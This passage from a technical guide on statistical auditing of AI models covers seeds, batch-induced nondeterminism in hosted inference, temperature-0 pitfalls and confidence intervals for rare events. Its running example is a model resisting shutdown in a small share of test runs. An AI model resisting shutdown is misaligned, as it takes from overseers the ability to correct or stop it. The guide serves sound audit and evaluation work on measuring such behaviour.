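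When a seed does not reproduce the original output, each rerun is a new random sample. Suppose the provider reruns the scenario 20 times, sees no resistance and disputes the finding. If the model resists in 1% of runs, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 reruns would show resistance, so the provider's result is very weak evidence against the transcript.

An auditor can learn much of what a replay would show by resampling from the saved transcript. The auditor can resend the conversation up to just before the model interfered and sample the next step 50 times. If the model interferes in 40 of the samples, something earlier in the conversation had already made interference likely. If it interferes in only one, the original was probably an unlucky draw at that step. A reasoning model's earlier thinking is also part of what led to that step. OpenAI can return this thinking in encrypted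 form, which developers can send back in later turns but cannot read. The company also stores responses for at least 30 days by default, so an auditor can retrieve the original even if nobody can generate it again.

### Comparing two conditions with the same random numbers

Seeds can also make a comparison more precise. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the model resists shutdown more often when the e-mail says nobody is monitoring it. The auditor could use one seed for run 1 with both versions of the e-mail, another seed for run 2 with both, and so on. Statisticians call this method common random numbers. If chance affects both runs in a pair in the same way, much of its effect cancels when the auditor subtracts one result from the other.

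For a single pair of runs, the variance of the difference is

Var(difference) = v1 + v2 − 2cov

where v1 and v2 are the variances of the two outcomes and cov is their covariance, which measures how far they vary together. A run with rate p has variance p(1 − p). If the rates are 10% and 12%, then v1 = 0.0900 and v2 = 0.1056, and the variance with independent runs is 0.1956. If the correlation between paired runs is 0.8, the covariance is 0.8 × √(0.0900 × 0.1056) = 0.078, and the variance falls to about 0.040, a fivefold reduction.

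In an audit with 300 pairs, the standard error of the difference falls from 2.6 percentage points to 1.1. The auditor would need nearly 1,500 independent runs per condition to match that precision. Even so, the 95% interval would extend about 2.3 points on either side of the two-point difference and still include zero.

The possible gain is smaller for rarer behaviours. If the rate is 1% in the first condition and 2% in the second, at least half the positives in the second have no matching positive in the first. The correlation therefore cannot exceed about 0.70, and the variance can fall by at most a factor of three.

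A correlation of 0.8 is also hard to achieve with a language model. The two versions of the e-mail give slightly different token probabilities, so the same random number eventually selects different tokens. After that, each shared random number applies to unrelated tokens in the two transcripts, and sharing the numbers adds very little correlation.

A simple model shows how quickly the benefit disappears. Suppose paired transcripts have a 1% chance of diverging at each token, and that their outcomes are independent if they diverge before the model has settled on what to do. The correlation is then roughly the share of pairs that are still identical at that point. For rates of 10% and 12% and 300 pairs, this gives:

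| Tokens before the outcome is settled | Correlation | Independent runs per condition for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.80 | about 1,490 |
| 50 | 0.61 | about 760 |
| 100 | 0.37 | about 470 |
| 200 | 0.13 | about 350 |
| 500 | 0.01 | about 300 |

The gain could be real for a short refusal, where the first few words decide the outcome. After 500 tokens it is gone, and a reasoning model may think for longer than that before its first action in a shutdown test. The 1% per-token rate is an assumption, but even at 0.1% the correlation would be only 0.17 after 1,792 tokens, the length of the reasoning in one of Microsoft's sample responses. Losing seeds therefore does little to reduce the precision auditors can achieve in long agentic runs.

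Auditors can still pair runs by scenario, which requires no seed. If 10% of scenarios always make both models resist, another 2% always make only the second resist, and the rest never cause resistance, then testing both models on the same scenarios cuts the variance of the estimated difference between them about tenfold. Pairing helps much less when repeated runs of the same scenario often give different results. If the models resist in 20% and 24% of runs on half the scenarios and never resist on the other half, the variance falls by only 12%.

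OpenAI recommended using a consistent seed when comparing prompts or models, saying this makes the comparison fair. Independent draws already favour neither side, so the most a shared seed can add is precision. The advice is also risky if an auditor takes it to mean one seed for the whole audit. If the seed worked perfectly, all 300 runs of a prompt would give the same output. For a model with a true rate of 1%, the audit would then report 0% with probability 99% and 100% with probability 1%.

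### What "three seeds" means in a report

Machine-learning papers often report an average over "three seeds". A reader will take this to mean that the researchers set three known starting numbers, which others could reuse to repeat the runs. On an endpoint without working seeds, the phrase means only that the auditor ran each test three times.

Suppose an auditor sends Claude the seeds 1, 2 and 3 through OpenAI's library and reports "three seeds per scenario". Anthropic ignores all three seeds, so the results are valid as three repetitions, but a second auditor who uses the same seeds will get new draws. Matching Claude's "seed 1" run with another model's "seed 1" run does not help either, because the two runs share no random numbers. The accurate description is "three repetitions per scenario; the endpoint did not support seeds".

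A report should say what it means by "seed", because the word is ambiguous even where seeds work. Larsen's refusal experiment used five seeds at each temperature, but at temperature 0 there was no random draw for them to control, so those five runs were effectively repetitions. An auditor may also use a seed on their own computer to choose or shuffle scenarios, which works regardless of what the provider offers. In automated audits, a "seed" can also be the short instruction from which an auditor model develops a scenario.

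### Why a single rate does not need a seed

The binomial model assumes that runs are independent and have the same probability of a positive. Neither condition requires knowing which random numbers the sampler used, so an auditor estimating a single model's rate of positives can let the provider choose a fresh random seed for every run without making the estimate worse.

Fresh draws are better than replayed seeds for checking another auditor's estimate. A model with a true rate of 2% would produce three or fewer positives in 300 runs about 15% of the time. If the first audit happened to find only three, a second auditor who replayed its seeds would find the same three and repeat the underestimate. With new draws, the second audit would add 300 runs of evidence.

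The draws do have to be fresh, and it is unclear whether they are under Claude's text watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that helps identify text from Claude. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark now covers models including Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, even when developers use them through the API. Anthropic says that word choices remain random but that "the source of the randomness is different". As the machine-learning writer Raschka understands it, a secret key and the most recent tokens determine a seed for each draw, and the seed determines which tokens the sampler favours.

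All 300 runs of one shutdown scenario begin from the same prompt, so on this reading they would favour the same opening tokens. The measured rate could then depend partly on the key, and a trivial rewording of the prompt might change the rate. Raschka's account does not specify how much fresh randomness each run also receives. Auditors can at least check for the worst case by counting identical transcripts, and they can spread their runs over several wordings of the scenario so that the result does not depend on a single set of favoured tokens.

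## Different outputs from identical requests in batched inference

Identical requests to a hosted model can return different texts even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The main reason is that a provider's server processes many customers' requests together, and the number it processes at once slightly changes the scores. If the top two tokens have almost equal scores, this change can reverse their order, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token.

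### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so they round the result of every addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. The same happens when it adds each of the other two 0.4s, so the total is 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair rounds to 100 and the second gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

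Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format with a precision of two to three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

The number of possible results grows quickly as a sum gets longer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows a program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals. A language model adds thousands of numbers to produce one entry in one layer.

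### How other requests change the order

Models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many processors that work in parallel. Because one request rarely keeps a GPU busy, the server groups requests into batches. It adds new requests and removes finished ones between tokens, so an auditor's request might share the GPU with five others for one token and forty for the next.

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, such as a sum. For speed, it divides the work differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a GPU with two processors. If the request is alone, the kernel splits its sum between the processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each processor can handle whole requests, and the kernel adds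 a, b, c and d from left to right. With the numbers in the three-digit example, the same request would get 101 when alone and 100 in a batch of four. The other requests affect this result only through the size of the batch, because their numbers never enter the sum.

A kernel has batch invariance if a request's result does not depend on the other requests in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab identifies three operations in which standard kernels lack it:

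- **Normalisation** rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, which requires the sum of their squares. In a large batch, one processor can do the whole sum for a token. In a small batch some processors would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several.
- **Matrix multiplication** produces entries that are long sums of products. Kernels may split these sums too when the batch is small. They may also switch to a different hardware instruction, which can have its own internal order of addition.
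- **Attention** combines information from all the earlier tokens in the text. While the model is writing, it processes only one new token per request at a time, so the kernel often has to split the sum over the earlier tokens to keep the GPU busy.

Attention results also depend on how the server divides up the text. Servers cache intermediate results for text they have already processed. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and 80 of a text's 128 tokens are already cached. If the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Without a cache it needs only four blocks, so it groups the additions differently. This could affect an auditor who sends the same shutdown scenario 300 times, because the server may process the full prompt for the first run and reuse cached results for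 later ones. Outputs can also vary without a cache. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a post about the open-source serving program SGLang, describes a test that put prompts with the same opening text into random batches. With the cache turned off, the prompts still produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials.

Even if every kernel is batch-invariant, the server can choose between kernels according to batch size. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the makeup of the batch or the amount of cached text changed the exact probabilities of a request's first 16 output tokens. For Llama-3.1-70B on four GPUs, the probabilities changed in 9 of 26 tests with SGLang and in 19 of 24 with vLLM, another widely used serving program. A model's sensitivity to other traffic therefore depends on the provider's software as well as on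 the model.

### What mixture-of-experts routing may add

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest router scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last slot, a rounding difference can change which one processes the token, and this can change the layer's output by far more than the rounding error itself.

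Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, compared expert routing in two programs running Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. They generated answers to 2,048 maths problems with SGLang and passed the same text through Megatron, a training program. About 10% of router decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Making Megatron reuse SGLang's routing decisions halved the divergence between the programs' token probabilities, to almost the level of a similar model without experts. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem and remedy.

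These percentages come from comparing two different programs and are probably higher than they would be for two batches on one server. They show that routing can amplify small numerical errors, but not by how much on a commercial endpoint.

Some mixture-of-experts systems also limit how many tokens an expert accepts from each batch. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) describes a scheme in which an expert keeps its highest-scoring tokens up to a limit and drops the rest. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) describes a similar competition between tokens for limited places. On such a server, the content of another customer's request could change the auditor's output, and rounding error would not be the cause. An outside auditor cannot see whether a provider uses such a scheme.

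### From a near-tie to a different text

Most rounding differences have no visible effect at temperature 0, because the top token is usually well ahead of the second. When the two are closer, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In one run reported by Yuan and colleagues, a model gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. With a different hardware setup or batch size, the probabilities were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have". The model wrote "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and the answers diverged.

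Once two outputs from the same request differ by a token, they rarely match for long afterwards, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then again while the server was handling other requests, generating 512 tokens each time. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

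The best-known demonstration is from Thinking Machines Lab, which asked Qwen3-235B, a large mixture-of-experts model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 answers gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The other differences arose later, at further points where the most likely next tokens were nearly tied.

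When the company repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels in place of the standard ones, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the variation on that server, because the replacement targeted only this mechanism and removed all of the variation. The experiment used one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 texts cannot be used to predict what another prompt or endpoint would produce.

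### The older explanation

Researchers already knew that temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs. According to Fu and colleagues, Atil and colleagues documented this in a large study in 2024. Many people had attributed it to the order in which a GPU adds numbers. A GPU's processors work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, so the total may vary from run to run if the GPU adds their results as they arrive. The software developer Willison (2025) wrote that he, like many others, had believed this explanation. Yuan and colleagues also describe the order of addition as depending on how the GPU schedules its threads.

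Thinking Machines Lab accepts that some GPU operations behave like this, but says language models don't normally use them to generate text. As evidence, the company multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. It then multiplied a single row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and got two different results, each perfectly repeatable. Gond and colleagues likewise say that the kernels in this part of a model don't add numbers in the order they arrive.

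Both accounts involve rounding, but they predict different results when an auditor rents a GPU and sends one request at a time to an otherwise idle server. Under the older account, identical requests could still produce different outputs. If Thinking Machines Lab is right, the outputs should be identical as long as the server also treats its cache the same way each time. The evidence so far favours this newer account, which also implies that switching to CPUs or Google's TPUs would not solve the problem, since servers using those chips also have to adapt to the size of their batches.

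When a model is hosted, the noise therefore comes from other customers' traffic, which the auditor can neither see nor control. This traffic may be similar for all runs made within the same few minutes.

### How large the effect is

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 in 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. On 30 competition maths problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation across the setups of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The 9.15 points amount to fewer than three problems, and on a set of 500 problems the standard deviation was about 1 point.

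Output length made a large difference. On the 30 problems, the length of the two reasoning models' answers to the same question had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens, compared with 100 to 200 tokens for the two models that do not reason first. Longer answers reach more near-ties, and Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens in reasoning models are often very close in probability. On the set of 500 problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. A hosted reasoning model that generates thousands of reasoning tokens before responding to a shutdown notice will probably diverge in most runs, even with the same random numbers.

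Using FP32 to reduce divergence doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and doing the arithmetic in 32. This kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

Auditors can't choose the format on a hosted model, and most can't set the temperature to 0 either, so the effect at higher temperatures matters more. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this effect directly in the token probabilities. They ran four open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on single GPUs, placed test questions in batches with randomly chosen other questions, and repeated each test 50 times. Across the runs, the probability varied by less than 0.01% for about 90% of the tokens they tracked, and by 5% for roughly 1% of them.

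The size of the variation depended mainly on the probability itself. It was significant for tokens with probabilities between 10% and 90%, and much smaller near 0 and 1. The softmax formula explains why. The scores vary by similar amounts everywhere, but if a token's score changes by a small amount d, its probability p changes by approximately

change in p = p(1 − p) · d

At p = 50%, a change of 0.1 in the score raises the probability to 52.5%. At p = 1%, the same change raises it only to 1.10%. (In the example of "know" and "have", the difference between the two scores shifted by about 0.12, so 0.1 is a plausible size for an unusually large disturbance.)

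Fu and colleagues conclude that the noise barely matters for improbable tokens. This is true of the absolute change in probability, but an auditor of rare behaviour may care more about the relative change, and a move from 1% to 1.10% is an increase of a tenth. The effect on an audit is limited because the score is as likely to fall as to rise. If the score is 0.1 higher in half the runs and 0.1 lower in the other half, the average probability is 1.005%. An auditor would then expect 3.01 positives in 300 runs instead of 3.00, a difference too small to detect. Noise that pushes many runs in the same direction would not cancel like this, and could make a confidence interval too narrow.

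Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at temperature 0.7 and came to a more worrying conclusion. They ran each of the 30 maths problems 16 times in each of six setups. In BF16, the reasoning model's average score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across the setups, which they attribute largely to limited precision. But random sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points in an average of 480 answers. One of the other models had exactly the same score in all six setups in FP32, which suggests that the researchers reused the same random numbers and that FP32 reproduced the draws. In BF16, rounding presumably broke the repetition and made each setup a partly new sample. That is a problem for someone who wants to repeat a particular set of runs, but it matters little to an auditor who wanted fresh draws anyway.

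Yuan and colleagues compared different setups and found more variation in small batches, whereas Fu and colleagues changed the other questions in the batch and found more variation in large ones. Neither study tested batches of more than 32 requests. An auditor therefore cannot assume that running an audit at night, when traffic is low, will reduce the noise.

Xin and colleagues provide the best evidence on the effect of load alone. They gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature 0, sending the requests 8 at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once.

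| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
| Accuracy under the three loads | 93.7% to 94.0% | 94.6% to 94.9% |

The wording often changed, but the final answer rarely did, and the changes in answers nearly cancelled out in the overall score. This noise therefore has fairly little effect on an average over many prompts. It affects individual results more, and those matter a great deal in an audit of rare behaviour. The share of final answers that changed is about the same as the 1% rate in the running example. If outcomes in a shutdown test changed as often, a second auditor at temperature 0 might find positives in different scenarios from the first, even if both found about the same number. It is unknown whether a decision to resist shutdown is more or less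 stable than a maths answer.

### The cost of deterministic serving

Batch-invariant kernels cannot always use the fastest way to divide the work. With Thinking Machines Lab's first version, Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds instead of 26 to answer 1,000 short requests, an increase of 61.5%. LMSYS built on these kernels and reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang's deterministic mode. The two figures come from different workloads, so better software may explain only part of the difference.

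SGLang's deterministic mode can also sample above temperature 0 using a seed sent with the request. The software computes a pseudo-random number for each token from the seed, adds it to the token's score, and outputs the token with the highest total. With the right distribution of random numbers, this selects tokens with the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. Repeating a request with the same seed produces the same output because the scores and the random numbers are both the same.

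This combination would be ideal for an auditor because it allows an exact replay at the default temperature. But Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used temperature 0 or top-p sampling. The outputs stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling. An auditor can arrange that on a private server but not on a public endpoint, where other customers choose their own settings.

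Tests in 2026 found that the deterministic modes could be much more expensive than the first figures suggested.

| Test | Deterministic mode compared with normal serving |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, Qwen3-8B | 61.5% more time |
| LMSYS, Qwen3-8B | 34.35% more time on average |
| Gond and colleagues, one of 11 requests needs determinism | 56% fewer tokens per second |
| Zhao and colleagues, large models | Up to 74% lower throughput |
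| Xin and colleagues, two models on four GPUs | 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token |

A provider might hesitate to offer deterministic answers because one request for them can slow every other request in the batch. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415 tokens per second.

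Researchers have since found faster methods. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text normally, recompute it in fixed-size groups, and discard any tokens that do not match. Only requests that need determinism go through this check, and more than half of those finish without discarding any tokens. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately, then pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries so that the kernels always divide the work the same way. They report 15% to 324% higher throughput than with batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast kernels but stop the server from switching between them as the batch changes. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, and changing the load no longer changed the answers.

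These are the developers' own benchmarks, and a large provider's traffic may be harder to handle. The guarantees also hold only while the model, hardware and software settings stay the same. An overhead of 4% to 17% is still much easier to justify than a doubling.

It is less clear which providers offer deterministic inference to paying customers. In January 2026, Gond and colleagues described it as largely confined to debugging and verification. Cohere and Scaleway promise the same output for the same seed, but they can do so reliably only if their arithmetic is also independent of other customers' requests. An auditor should therefore test whether outputs match at both busy and quiet times.

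### Repeating a prompt at temperature 0

Some endpoints still accept a temperature of 0. An auditor might send the shutdown scenario to one of them 100 times, find no resistance, and calculate a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 3.6%. The calculation assumes 100 independent draws from the model's probabilities, but at temperature 0 the model makes no draws. If the arithmetic were perfectly stable, all 100 transcripts would be the same, and the auditor would have only one observation.

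On a real server the transcripts may differ because rounding can resolve a few near-ties between tokens differently from one request to the next. This variation makes it harder for the auditor to notice the mistake of treating 100 transcripts as 100 samples of the model's behaviour.

A simple example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose one two-way choice decides whether the model resists shutdown, and batching shifts the difference between the two scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability of resisting at temperature 1 determines the usual difference between the scores. The table gives the share of repeats at temperature 0 in which the model would resist.

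| Probability of resisting at T = 1 | Share of repeats that resist at T = 0 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 40% | 0.003% |
| 45% | 2.2% |
| 48% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 79% |
| 55% | 97.8% |
| 60% | 99.997% |

An auditor who saw resistance in 2 of 100 repeats at a low temperature might call the behaviour rare, even though the model would resist in about 45% of runs at temperature 1. If the probability at temperature 1 were 40%, the auditor would almost certainly see no resistance, and the interval's upper limit of 3.6% would be far below the rate for users at the default setting. A behaviour with a true rate of 1% at temperature 1 would never appear, however many times the auditor repeated the prompt.

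The Feynman experiment is probably a real case of this. "New York City" followed the first 102 tokens in only 0.8% of the repeats, which could happen only because its first token was nearly tied with "Queens". At temperature 1, the model would most likely produce it far more often.

The percentages in the right-hand column also depend on the server. If the provider installed batch-invariant kernels, every row except the exact tie would become 0% or 100%, without any change to the model's weights. Two auditors could therefore measure 2% and 0% for the same model if the provider updated its software between their audits.

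This problem affects published experiments too. In Larsen's study of refusals, Qwen 2.5's five responses at temperature 0 differed for 82% of requests, presumably because the server's arithmetic varied between runs. The share of requests with inconsistent labels at temperature 0 therefore depends on Larsen's server as well as on the models.

Repeats at temperature 0 show how stable an endpoint is, and a customer who runs a product at that temperature may want to know how often its answers change. An auditor who reports repeats should give the number of distinct texts and describe the result as a measure of the endpoint's consistency. To estimate a rate at temperature 0, it is better to write 100 different shutdown scenarios and run each once. Each scenario then tests a new choice by the model, and the results can support an estimate for the wider population of scenarios from which the auditor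 drew them.

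## Sample sizes and confidence intervals for rare behaviours

The calculations here assume the best case for an auditor, in which every run is an independent draw with the same probability of a positive. Even then, three positives in 300 runs are weak evidence about the true rate, and the most common formula for a confidence interval makes that evidence look stronger than it is.

### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

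The textbook 95% interval, known as the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the estimated rate k/n. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. About 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

For 3 positives in 300 runs, the standard error is 0.57 percentage points and the interval runs from −0.1% to 2.1%, although a rate cannot be negative. For no positives in 300 runs, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly rules out any chance that the model resists shutdown.

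The interval also misses the true rate far too often. If the true rate is 1%, an auditor has a 20% chance of seeing 0 or 1 positives in 300 runs, and either result gives an interval that ends below 1%. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate in only about 80% of audits. Almost all the misses make the model look safer than it is.

More runs improve the Wald interval's coverage only if they produce more positives. Even with 3,000 runs, an audit of a behaviour with a true rate of 0.1% will produce three positives on average, and its Wald interval will contain the true rate only about 80% of the time.

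### The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

The Wald interval fails because it calculates the standard error from the estimate itself, so an estimate that is too low also gets too small an error bar. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate rate p instead. It contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving this for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two limits:

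[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which earlier sections called the exact binomial method, is calculated from the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation. For k observed positives, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which k or more positives would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

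| Interval | 3 positives in 300 | 0 positives in 300 | How often it contains a true rate of 1% (300 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.1% to 2.1% | 0% to 0% | 80% |
| Wilson | 0.3% to 2.9% | 0% to 1.3% | 97% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.2% to 2.9% | 0% to 1.2% | 99% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated evaluations to test confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), including the Wald interval. They drew 100 true success rates and generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Few of the true rates were near zero, because they were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Coverage falls much further below 95% when the true rate is near zero, as it nearly always is in audits of rare behaviour.

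The bootstrap, a popular method, also did badly. It involves drawing new data sets from the observed results and measuring how much the estimate varies between them. If all 300 results are 0, every new data set is also all zeros, so the interval again has no width.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary. But Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, which may justify the extra width for a safety claim. In the running example, the extra width is about a tenth of a percentage point.

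### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the auditor believes about the rate before the audit. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k positives in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), which most statistical software includes. The middle 95% of this distribution is the 95% credible interval.

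For 3 occurrences in 300 samples, the 95% credible interval runs from 0.4% to 2.9%. Given the prior, there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies inside this interval. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals the same way.

The choice of prior matters when positives are few. An auditor who expected rates of around 1% might choose the prior Beta(1, 99), and the same three positives would give an interval from 0.3% to 2.2%. Using this prior instead of a uniform one has the same effect as adding 98 hypothetical clean runs to the data. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the uniform prior because it leaves the result to the data, and a provider and an auditor who disagree about a model are more likely to accept it.

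### How many clean runs exclude a rate

If the model never resists shutdown in n runs, the useful question is how high the true rate could still be. A model with rate p produces n clean runs with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the rate at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

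p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate after 300 clean runs is about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, at most about 5% of such audits would come out clean. The Clopper-Pearson interval in the table has a higher upper limit of 1.2% because it is two-sided and allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction.

The next table gives the exact number of runs needed to exclude a rate at 95% one-sided confidence when the model resists in none, one or two of them.

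| Rate to exclude | No positives | One positive | Two positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

When the rate is ten times lower, an audit needs ten times as many runs. For a long agentic test, 30,000 runs may cost more than an outside auditor can afford.

An audit will also sometimes fail to show that a model meets the standard when it does. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of seeing no instances of the behaviour in 299 runs is only 22%. Even at a true rate of 0.1%, it is only 74%. An auditor trying to show that a rate is below 1% should therefore plan for more than 299 runs, unless there is good reason to think the rate is far lower.

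Errors by the judge model also limit these claims. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent transcripts, an audit of 2,995 runs has a 95% chance of producing at least one false positive. A person can read a handful of flagged transcripts and correct the wrong flags. Finding the positives the judge missed is much harder, because they are among thousands of transcripts marked clean.

### Telling two rates apart

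Comparing two models takes more runs than most people expect. To detect a difference between rates p1 and p2 with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power (an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real), the number of runs per model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

| Rates to tell apart | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | about 280 |
| 1% and 3% | about 770 |
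| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

An audit with 300 runs per model can show that one model resists shutdown five times as often as another, but it has only about a 17% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 2%.

Bayesian analysis can describe such a weak result more informatively than "not significant" does. Bowyer and colleagues suggest drawing thousands of pairs of rates from the two models' updated distributions and counting how often one model's rate is higher. If one model resists in 3 of 300 runs and another in 6 of 300, there is about an 83% probability that the second has the higher rate. That might justify more runs, but it is too weak to report as a main finding.

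### Error bars and the case against lowering the temperature

*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Evan Miller of Anthropic, gives general advice on planning and reporting evaluations. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and printing the standard error in brackets beneath each score. He also recommends testing models on the same questions, analysing the differences question by question, and calculating beforehand how small a difference the test could detect. In one of his examples, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions.

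Miller's error bars come from the central limit theorem, so Bowyer and colleagues' criticism applies to them. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Miller's examples are benchmarks with scores well above zero and often thousands of questions. An auditor of rare behaviour can follow Miller's advice on design but use a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval for the result.

Miller splits the variance of an average score over n questions into two parts:

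Var(average) = [Var(x) + E(σ²)] / n

Here x is the model's success rate on a question, so Var(x) measures how much that rate varies between questions. E(σ²) is the average variance between runs of the same question, and running each question K times divides it by K. In Miller's example, the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Running each question twice then cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

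Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the second part, the variance between runs. In his example with true-or-false questions, temperature 0 turns every success rate above 50% into 100% and every rate below it into 0%. This eliminates the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one run per question, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, but at temperature 0 repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

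Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average is 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 at temperature 0. Rare behaviour can disappear completely. If a model choosing between two options has a 1% chance of resisting at temperature 1, it never resists at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature is therefore a bad way to reduce noise, and auditors lose little if they can no longer do it.

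Miller's better method requires token probabilities. If the answer is a single token, the auditor can read its probability directly and remove the variance between runs without changing the model's behaviour. This does not work when the model reasons before it answers, and most of the newest hosted models do not return these probabilities.

### Drawing rare outcomes more often

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs by a large factor. The auditor draws outputs from a second distribution, q, in which the behaviour is more common, and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of output x under the original model and h(x) is 1 for a positive and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n draws is

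(1/n) · Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Each draw has weight p/q, so a positive that is ten times more likely under q than under p counts as a tenth of a positive. The estimate is unbiased as long as q can produce every output that p can.

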